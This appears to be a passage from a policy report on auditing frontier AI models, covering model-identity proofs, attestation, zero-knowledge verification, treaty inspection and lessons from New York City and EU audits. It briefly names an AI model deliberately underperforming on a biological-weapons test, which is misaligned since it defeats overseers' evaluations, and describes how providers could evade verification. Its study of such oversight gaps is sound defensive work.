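2. **The model and data.** The protocol should identify the version, its settings and the parts to examine. It should also specify how auditors select the test cases, some of which should stay secret.
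3. **The method.** For a circuit, this includes all seven of Mahale's choices and the number of connections. For a probe, it includes the training examples, the threshold and the comparison set.
4. **The checks.** A circuit should beat random circuits of equal size. A probe should react when the model follows an instruction to underperform and stay quiet when it has a harmless habit such as double negatives.
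5. **The required agreement.** At least two teams should work separately, and the protocol should state how many defensible analyses must support the claim.
6. **The response to a failure.** If the teams disagree, the auditor should report both results and turn to other tests, instead of repeating the analysis until one side wins.
7. **The records.** The developer or auditor has to keep the code, the model version and the discarded results so that a foreign regulator can repeat the work.

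The regulators could apply different tolerances to the same evidence. If 88% of the agreed analyses supported a statement, a regulator with a tolerance of 20% could accept it and one with a tolerance of 5% could reject it.

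## Proving that the audited model is the one in use

If an auditor in Illinois tests a model in March and publishes a report in June, a regulator in Seoul who reads it may be dealing with a different model under the same name. The change may be innocent, since developers keep improving their products, and Marino and Lane point out that a system may change as soon as its assessors finish. But a provider could also change the system quietly to cut costs. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways to do this, such as switching to a smaller model at busy times, storing the weights less precisely, shortening the model's reasoning or reusing an old answer. Customers see only the text, so they are unlikely to notice if this affects a small share of requests.

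The general solution is to record exactly what the auditor tested, make the servers prove what they are running, and compare the two.

### Four steps from the audit to the server

An auditor can identify a model in a public report without revealing its weights by publishing a cryptographic hash of the weights file. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

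The record should also cover the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the safeguards, the tools the model can use, and settings such as numerical precision. The auditor can hash each part and then hash the list of hashes. If the final hash later differs, the auditor can compare the lists to find which part changed. If a filter has only ten possible settings, anyone could hash all ten and see which one matches, so the developer should add secret random characters to short items like this before hashing them.

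**Sign.** The auditor and the developer sign the list and enter it in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed.

**Attest.** The server runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that is isolated from the rest of the machine and encrypts its memory. The chip hashes the software it loads there and signs the result with a secret key that the machine's operator cannot extract. That software hashes the model's files and includes those hashes in the signed statement, called an attestation. (Conformity assessors use the same word for a statement that something meets a standard.)

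The regulator sends the server a fresh random number, which the server must include in its attestation so that it cannot reuse an old attestation. The regulator then checks the chip maker's signature and compares the hashes in the attestation with those in the audit report.

| Step | What it proves | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Which files the auditor examined, if the auditor calculated the hashes | That anyone uses those files |
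| Sign | Who vouched for the list, and when | That the list is true |
| Attest | Which software and files this server loaded | What the developer's other servers run |
| Compare | That this server runs the audited version | That the audit was any good |

A developer could run the audited model on a few servers for regulators and send everyone else's requests to cheaper machines. To prevent this, servers should provide an attestation with each response, so that ordinary customers can check it too. Another gap is that the model may use outside services, such as another company's search engine, whose results can change without affecting any of the hashes.

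### When a new hash requires a new audit

The hash changes just as completely when a developer corrects a spelling mistake in the system prompt as when it removes a biological-weapons filter. Regulators therefore need a rule for deciding which changes matter. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the assumptions they depend on and to lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. New releases and serious incidents would trigger a review. For a frontier model, the rule might look like this:

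| Change | What the auditor does |
|---|---|
| New wording in the system prompt, with no new function | Logs the new hash and runs a set of automated safety tests |
| A different filter, or a new threshold for an existing one | Repeats the tests of the safeguards |
| Weights stored less precisely | Repeats the tests of abilities and refusals |
| Further training, or a tool that lets the model act in new ways | Audits the model again but keeps the findings on governance |

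The auditor should compare each version of the model with the audited version, rather than with the previous one. Otherwise a developer could make a major change through a series of minor ones.

### Audits inside trusted hardware

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated that trusted hardware can also run the audit itself. In this design, the developer encrypts its model and the auditor encrypts the test questions and code. Both check the hardware environment's attestation before uploading anything. The tests run inside the environment, which releases only a total score and an attestation that ties the score to hashes of the model, questions and code. Customers who later use the model in a similar environment receive an attestation that links their prompt and the model's answer to that score.

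The auditor never sees the weights, and the developer cannot train on the questions because it never sees them. This arrangement would suit the secret part of an international test. But if only a total score were reported, nobody could read the worst transcripts.

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which use ordinary processors instead of GPUs. The model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight to save memory. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for a less compressed version on a GPU. At those speeds, a test with 10,000 answers of 500 tokens each would take about 31 days on one enclave and about seven hours on the GPU.

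Schnabl and colleagues report that their method costs 21.7 times as much as running the model on a GPU, but their price table gives roughly that ratio for an ordinary processor without the secure environment. In the secure environment, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on a GPU, or about 48 times as much. The 10,000-answer test would still cost only $290, so speed is a bigger problem than price for a model of this size. The researchers expect a version on secure GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU use.

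Frontier models are large and usually run across many chips. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues noted that secure GPUs did not support running one model across several GPUs. Song adds that GPU attestation does not cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

A developer could also have a compressed model audited and sell the original on the strength of that audit, since the design can prove that the compressed model came from that original. But the two may behave differently. On a test of general knowledge, the compressed model scored 51.4% and the fuller version 58.9%, although other settings may explain part of the gap. The auditor should test the version that customers use.

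Everyone also has to trust the hardware maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack these environments. A Chinese regulator might not accept an attestation signed by Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several companies' hardware so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. This makes the result harder to fake, but it also increases the risk of a leak, because breaking one environment is enough to expose the model and the questions.

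### Proofs that need no trusted chip

With a zero-knowledge proof, anyone can check that a computation was correct without trusting the hardware or seeing the secret numbers used in it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applied this to model tests. A developer publishes a hash of its weights and, for each test question, a proof that the model with that hash gives the stated answer. Anyone can check the proofs and calculate the score.

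A customer who later doubts an answer can challenge the developer to prove that the audited model could have produced it. The developer can produce this proof after sending the answer, so customers get answers without delay.

Creating these proofs was slow. For a language model with 250,000 parameters, proving a single token took 2,781 seconds and required a 219-gigabyte file. One machine would have needed 32 days to prove a test with 1,000 one-token answers. South and colleagues accepted that their system was not yet practical for frontier models.

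Other systems could already handle much larger models. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, cites zkLLM, a 2024 system that proved computations by models with up to 13 billion parameters in less than 15 minutes each. More recently, Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, proved parts of a computation by the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Solberg proved complete sequences from Qwen2.5-32B and compared his system with FlashProve, which Anthropic built and tested on Llama 4 Maverick. The time for FlashProve comes from *Maverick* (2026), a paper about a rival method with the same name as the model.

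| System | Parameters | What it proved | Time to prove | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 | One token | 2,781 seconds | Far too slow for large models |
| Lim and Yong | 70 billion | 5 of the 163 parts of one computation | 1,259 seconds | Says nothing about the other 158 parts |
| Solberg | 32 billion | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds on one GPU | Gradually reveals the weights |
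| Anthropic's FlashProve | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | The next token after 1,024 others | 58.8 seconds on one GPU | By default, checks only that token |

The times are not directly comparable because the hardware and the tasks differ. Even for zkLLM, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured 33.6 seconds on a model with 7 billion parameters, while *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reported 388.3 seconds on one of the same size. An auditor given such a figure should ask which hardware and sequence length were used and which steps the time includes.

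Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the computation they verify but cost only about 6.4 cents per 4,096-token request. Proving 10,000 such requests would cost about $640 and take one GPU 11 days, which is affordable for an audit but not for every response from a popular service. Unlike FlashProve, Solberg's system does not fully hide the model's weights, because its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, and an audit of 10,000 requests would produce about half that many. He therefore recommends the system for models whose weights are already public.

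Both systems prove the computation of a version of the model converted to whole-number arithmetic, not the original. The conversion is needed because a proof requires every step to have exactly one correct result, and GPUs round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on how many requests they process together. Solberg's converted version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the original in 86.3% of cases and scores 81.8% on a general knowledge test, compared with 83.2% for the original.

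Song objects that such a proof concerns a substitute, while customers use the original. Solberg answers that a company can serve the converted model to customers. In his tests, the converted model was 30% faster than the original with one user, but with 32 users it generated text at 79% of the speed of a common 8-bit version. If a developer served the converted model, the auditor should test it too, so that the audit and the proof both concern the model the public uses.

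Song's own system checks random samples of the original computation and allows for normal rounding. Its default settings would let a provider skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every response and still pass. Lowering that tolerance to 10% would make proofs about 6.6 times as expensive. The system can catch a provider that switches to a much cheaper model for a whole response, but an audit would need a stricter setting.

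### Re-running a sample of outputs

An auditor with access to the weights can use less computation by repeating only some of the model's calculations. The server can save a compact fingerprint of the model's activations while it writes each answer. The auditor then feeds the same text through the audited model and checks whether the activations match within a tolerance. Comparing only the text would cause false alarms, because one rounding difference can change a word and then everything after it. *TOPLOC* (Ong et al.) needs only 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In the paper's tests, the method caught every altered model or prompt without a false alarm, and checking was much faster than generating the original text.

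The auditor needs the weights and the full conversation, including any hidden instructions, so this work usually has to be done in the developer's secure room.

The choice of sample matters as much as the method. Suppose 5% of a developer's responses go to South Korea, and it secretly uses a cheaper model for a tenth of those. The cheaper model then writes 0.5% of all responses. If the auditor re-runs 300 responses from around the world, the chance of including at least one of them is:

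1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

With only 30 responses, all from South Korea, the chance is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. Each regulator that relies on a shared audit should therefore ask for a sample from its own market.

The provider must also commit to its records before it learns which ones the auditor will check. In *VeriLLM* (2025), the provider publishes hashes of the model's intermediate results before a random process selects the positions to re-run. If a checker finds a mismatch, a zero-knowledge proof can settle the dispute.

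Lim and Yong show how an audit can fail without an outside source of randomness. Their test of a 70-billion-parameter model always checked the first and last parts of the computation, plus three of the 161 parts in between. If exactly one of those 161 was false, the chance of selecting it was 3/161, or 1.9%, and it would take 160 independent audits to have a 95% chance of selecting it at least once. A larger sample would help only if the provider could not predict it. If the provider's own records determined the selection, the provider could keep changing them until the false part was not selected. Even if the sample covered 100 of the 161 parts, this would take fewer than three attempts on average, and each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on a small model.

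### States that do not trust each other

Rival governments have a harder problem because each may suspect the other of controlling the chip maker, hiding a data centre or training an undeclared model. The signatories of the Paris Declaration can begin with common evaluation standards, but rivals would first need evidence that the other side's account of its training is true and complete.

The size of frontier training runs helps inspectors. Suppose an agreement covers runs above 10²⁶ operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. With 100,000 chips, such a run takes:

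10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

A data centre of that size uses as much electricity as a small city, so it is hard to hide from satellites and power companies. The same run on 5,000 chips would take about 19 months but would be much easier to hide.

Inspectors can check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and hashes each copy along with the training data used since the last one. After it hands over the hashes, the inspectors choose some intervals at random and re-run them on machines that both sides trust. Suppose there are 1,000 intervals and the developer lied about ten. Re-running 20 would take about 2% of the original compute and have an 18% chance of including at least one of the ten. For a 95% chance, the inspectors would need to re-run about 260, or roughly a quarter of the whole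 run.

Zero-knowledge proofs could keep the training data secret, but they are far too slow to cover a large training run. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) took 130.6 seconds to produce a proof covering 512 tokens for the largest model it tested, which had 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proving a training run of 10 trillion tokens would take about 81,000 years on the same equipment. For the foreseeable future, such proofs can cover only small samples.

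Two reports from 2025 approach the problem from opposite directions. Baker, Kulp and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, begin with the methods. They describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features built into AI chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to the chips, and three approaches that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. If one layer failed, the others might still expose a violation. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, begin with possible agreements and examine how states could verify each one. Their approach is more useful to negotiators, because some promises are much easier to check than others:

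| What a state wants to know | What could work now | What needs years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Where the large data centres are | Declarations, satellite images, electricity records and site visits | Finding small, scattered groups of chips |
| How much computing they do | Rough estimates from chip counts and power use | Monitoring devices that the host country cannot tamper with |
| Whether a declared training run was as described | Records and repeated intervals, if inspectors may see the data | Proofs that hide the data at frontier scale |
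| Which model a server runs | Attestation, where both sides trust the chip maker | Chips that rival states can both verify |
| Whether there was a secret training run | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | A reliable account of every advanced chip |

Baker and colleagues cautioned that many of the technologies they described did not exist yet or had not been seriously tested. Governments that want an agreement soon would do better to start with declarations and site visits, and to develop the monitoring devices together so that neither side has to trust the other's design.

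These methods, from a simple hash to a treaty inspection, can identify a model or describe how a developer trained it, but none can prove that the model is safe or lawful. South and colleagues acknowledge that their proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". If a model deliberately does badly on a biological-weapons test, its developer can produce a valid proof of the low score, and every server will show the correct hash. A model with the correct hash can also be lawful in Illinois but violate China's content rules. A state could prove that it kept a training run below 10²⁶ operations, and the resulting model could still be dangerous.

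## What follows from an audit finding

Knowing exactly which model an auditor tested is useful only if somebody acts on the result. The laws on frontier models leave much of the response to a finding unspecified. Two older regimes, for hiring tools in New York City and large online platforms in the EU, have run long enough to show how an audit can fail to change anything.

### From the signed report to the re-test

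In the earlier example, a developer's safety committee approved a model on 13 May, a day after its release. Suppose this happened in 2028 and the developer receives its Illinois audit report on 1 February 2029.

The auditor has to decide how much the late approval matters. Financial auditors choose among four opinions. An unqualified opinion means the accounts are right in all material respects, and a qualified one means they are right "except for" a stated problem. An adverse opinion means the problems undermine the accounts as a whole, and a disclaimer means the auditor could not get enough evidence to form one. One late approval would probably lead to the equivalent of a qualified opinion. If staff routinely released models first and sought the committee's approval afterwards, an adverse opinion would be more appropriate.

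The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report by 3 March. Under the Act passed by the Illinois General Assembly, it may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and why. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. Removing the committee members' names would do little harm, but removing the approval date would hide the failure.

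A good correction plan names the cause, the remedy, the person responsible and a deadline. For example, if the release software let an engineer publish a model without a recorded approval, the remedy is to make the software block such releases. The auditor can check this by attempting a mock release with no approval on file, which is much faster than waiting for real releases.

Illinois requires neither a correction plan nor a re-test. The auditor may recommend improvements, and the developer may ignore them until the next annual audit. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires more of online platforms. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) quotes the Act's three grades of opinion: "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative". For anything less than "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timeframe. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) describes a duty to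 take the measures needed to implement those recommendations. The platform must report within a month what it has done, but it can reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes any alternative measures. Illinois could easily copy this rule, and a developer would then at least have to explain publicly why it did not fix a known fault.

### Penalties and lawsuits

| | Who receives the finding | Duty to correct | Maximum penalty |
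|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Developer; redacted copy for the public, state agency and attorney general | None beyond continuing to comply with the Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| California | Company that had the audit | None; the auditor suggests remedies | None for the finding itself; $1 million per violation if it reveals a breach of SB 53 |
| EU AI Act | AI Office, if it obtains the report | The Commission can order corrections | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
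| White House Accord | Committee of the company's board | The committee ensures that problems are addressed, with no deadline | None |

In Illinois, a developer can pass its audit and still face a penalty. The auditor assesses whether the developer "substantially complied" with its own framework, but the attorney general can sue over any failure to comply with it. The late approval could therefore bring a penalty of up to $1 million even if the auditor considered it an isolated lapse. Only the attorney general can bring such a case, because the Act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations.

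These are small sums for a frontier developer. A $1 million penalty would be 0.01% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion. The EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion would be €300 million. But an unfavourable Illinois report does not automatically lead to a European fine. The Commission would have to establish that the developer intentionally or negligently broke the AI Act, and a late committee approval might not be enough by itself.

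The AI Office also has limited staff for such cases. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that the Office had 145 employees, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission had asked for another 38 to help with enforcement. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that urged the Commission to use its powers early, wanted the Office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. A published audit report that identifies a specific failure could help the Office choose which providers to focus on.

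Under the final California law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor gives the report to the audited company, which doesn't have to publish any of it.

The audit may matter more if someone later sues the developer for harm. According to the successive versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), California's legislature gradually reduced the legal protection it offered:

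- The bill first made certification an affirmative defence, so a developer could have escaped liability by proving that an approved body had certified its model.
- A later version created a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could have overcome with evidence.
- Under the final law, an audit performed to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

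Mondaq says the exact meaning of this phrase is unclear, but that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also hurt the developer, since Cooley warns that its findings may become evidence in litigation. For example, if the auditor warned about a faulty filter in March and the filter's failure injured someone in June, the injured person's lawyer would want the jury to see that report. The legislature was right to drop the stronger versions, because without an agreed method for auditing a developer, it would have protected companies based on certificates whose value nobody could judge.

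The Accord has no legal penalty. According to the National Law Review, it also does not specify what the board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. A company that publicly claimed to have passed an audit it had failed might still face a case under other laws for deceiving consumers or investors.

### When another regulator has not seen the failure

An official at the AI Office could read about the late approval on the developer's website in March 2029. If she needed the unredacted report to assess compliance with EU law, she could demand it from the developer under the AI Act, without help from Illinois. South Korea's ministry could also demand documents if it suspected a violation of its own law. A British or Japanese official would probably depend on the public version or on the developer's cooperation.

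Failures that never appear in a public report are harder to pass on. Some channels exist, but most carry something other than an audit finding:

| Channel | What it carries | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Publication under Illinois law | Redacted audit reports | Required from 2028 |
| Illinois officials' power to forward reports | Critical safety incidents, to the legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government | In the Act, at officials' discretion |
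| Article 78 of the EU AI Act | Confidential information, to foreign regulators with a suitable confidentiality arrangement | In force, but only where an arrangement exists |
| Annual reports by California's designated verifiers | Their methods and changes in governance or funding, with no findings about developers | Required, beginning at least a year after designation |
| Paris Declaration | Non-sensitive findings in a standard format | Promised |
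| White House Accord | Standards and best practices, shared among the companies | Promised |

No law on frontier models appears to require one country's regulator to tell another that a developer has failed an audit. Governments could close much of this gap without a treaty if each regulator that relies on a developer's safety framework required the developer to report, within a fixed number of days, any audit finding elsewhere that contradicts the framework. The duty would fall on the developer because it knows who has received its framework, which a regulator in Illinois may not know.

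Auditors may also reach different conclusions about the same company. Suppose the Illinois auditor reports substantial compliance, while an auditor hired under the Accord reports that the release controls did not work as intended. Both reports may be correct, because one covers the whole year and the other a single control. A regulator that receives both should compare the model versions, periods, criteria and evidence before deciding that either is wrong. If the auditors disagree about a fact, such as whether the software could block a release, they can repeat the mock release together. If they disagree about how serious a one-day delay is, each regulator has to decide under its own law. The developer should not be free to show a regulator only the more favourable report.

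A developer may also respond to a bad report by hiring a different auditor. Companies listed in the United States must announce a change of auditor within four business days and disclose certain recent disagreements with the former auditor. The former auditor then writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. None of the frontier AI laws contains a similar rule, although experience with platform audits has shown why one might be useful.

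### Hiring audits in New York City

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law covers employers that use certain automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must have checked the tool for racial and gender bias within the past year, and the employer has to publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

The central measurement is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 33 of 150 women, the rates are 30% and 22%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.22 ÷ 0.30, or about 0.73. Regulators of employment discrimination often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the ratio, but not to repair the tool or stop using it. Other laws against discrimination still apply,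 so publishing a poor result can lead to a lawsuit.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, or 4.6% and 3.3% of employers. These percentages are not compliance rates, because the law applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. Nobody outside the companies could tell how many used a covered tool. If only 20 did, 18 reports would mean 90% of them had published, but if 200 did, only 9% had.

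Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result also had a reason to conclude that the law didn't cover its tool. Applicants who saw only the published audits could easily have thought automated hiring was fairer than it was.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and had received only two complaints in about two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, three-quarters did not reach the right department. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

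Complaints were always likely to be rare, since applicants can't complain about a missing audit unless they know that software helped reject them. The penalties are also small. The first violation costs up to $500 and each later one up to $1,500, and every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Using an unaudited tool for 30 days could therefore cost up to $44,000, which might worry a small shop but not a large bank.

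### Platform audits in the EU

The DSA's annual audits have covered the largest platforms and search engines since August 2023. The auditors' full reports go to the European Commission and a national regulator, and the platforms publish versions without confidential information. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for violations.

The reports do contain criticism. KPMG (2026) compared the first two rounds:

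| Opinion | 2023/24 | 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

These percentages probably refer to individual duties, because a single negative conclusion makes the overall audit opinion on a platform negative. In the first round, auditors often found that platforms had violated duties such as handling users' reports of illegal content.

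The improvement may be smaller than it looks. Each column adds up to 100%, so the figures seem to leave out duties that auditors declined to judge. Suppose auditors assess 100 duties, with 72 positive, 17 positive with comments and 11 negative. If they decline to judge five of the 11 failures the following year and nothing else changes, the negative share falls to 6 ÷ 95, or 6.3%, and the positive share rises to 75.8%. There is no evidence that this happened, but the percentages alone cannot rule it out. KPMG also audits platforms under the DSA, so it has an interest in showing that the audits work.

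Auditors declined to conclude on some of the most important duties, so the public learned least from them about the conduct the Commission was investigating. By the end of the first round, the Commission was investigating seven of the audited services. KPMG found that all seven reports contained disclaimers on particular duties, and that two auditors disclaimed an opinion on the service as a whole. Tech Policy Press' *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms* reports, for example, that Meta's auditor would not assess most of the duties to identify and reduce systemic risks because the Commission was investigating them.

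The firms that declined to give an opinion did so by choice. X's auditor, FTI Consulting, gave negative opinions in areas under active investigation, including systemic risk, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (2025). A shortage of time does not explain why other firms declined, since FTI Consulting (2024) had finished its work on 26 August, three days after the audited year ended. X then replaced FTI. Of the 19 services that had published two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. X may have had reasons other than the negative opinions, but auditors that want to keep their clients will have noticed the change.

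Auditors also interpreted similar duties differently. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms on the rule that influencers must be able to declare that a post is advertising. The auditors found every platform compliant, although they seemed to understand the rule differently and tested it with varying rigour. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined four first-round reports, including those on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and found inconsistent methods and weak testing of the platforms' algorithms. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) studied the reports on 19 services and found significant problems with how auditors verified platforms' transparency data.

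Differences between auditing firms explain only part of this variation. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* notes that EY audited five of the eight social media platforms in the first round, and criticises the reports overall as repetitive and unambitious. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* adds that many of the large firms already had business relationships with the platforms.

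The Commission's own investigations had more visible consequences. In December 2025 it issued its first fine under the DSA, ordering X to pay €120 million over its misleading blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The Commission had opened that case in December 2023, months before FTI began its audit, so the audit did not prompt the investigation, though it may have supplied useful evidence. The Commission has also used investigations to obtain binding commitments, for instance from AliExpress. Two years of audits have not shown that an auditor's negative opinion reliably leads the regulator to act.

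### Why the results were weak

Vague criteria caused the most serious problems in Europe. The DSA requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks, which leaves each auditor to decide what is enough. KPMG found that platforms' risk assessments ranged from very short to very long, and that some did not estimate how likely or serious the risks were. The phrase "substantially complied" could cause the same problem in Illinois unless auditors agree on how to grade deviations.

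In New York City, the larger problem was that employers could decide whether the law applied to them. Illinois has largely avoided this by setting numerical thresholds for computing power and revenue. Its state agency must also publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. From 2029, anyone could compare that list with the published audits to see which developers had not produced one, which the student investigators could not do. The list would still omit a developer that wrongly failed to file. Developers that do file also have a different kind of discretion, because they write the frameworks that auditors use to assess them.

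Weak enforcement made both problems worse. A city department found one violation where state auditors found 17, which gave employers little reason to interpret the law cautiously. In the EU, the possible fines are large, but platforms have seen little connection between the audit opinion they receive and what the Commission does next.

Critics argue that such audits are worse than useless because they lend companies credibility they have not earned. The New York ratios and the eight favourable findings on influencers support this view. Readers of both saw a reassuring result without knowing how many bad results were missing or how thoroughly the auditor had checked. The best evidence against it is the fall in negative DSA opinions. Some of that fall probably reflects real repairs, since platforms had to respond to each recommendation in writing. This evidence is modest because the auditors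 measured the improvement themselves and nobody has compared the platforms with similar unaudited ones.

An audit that no law required offers better evidence that a finding can change conduct. In 2018, researchers published the error rates of facial-analysis products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. All three companies' products did especially badly on women with darker skin. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test about a year later and found that the three companies' error rates for these women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the researchers had not named the first time, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. The named companies may have improved partly by preparing for the test, and two unnamed companies are a small comparison group. But the researchers measured every product in the same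 way, published the bad results under the companies' names and retested the products. A frontier AI law could require auditors to do all of this, but none does yet.
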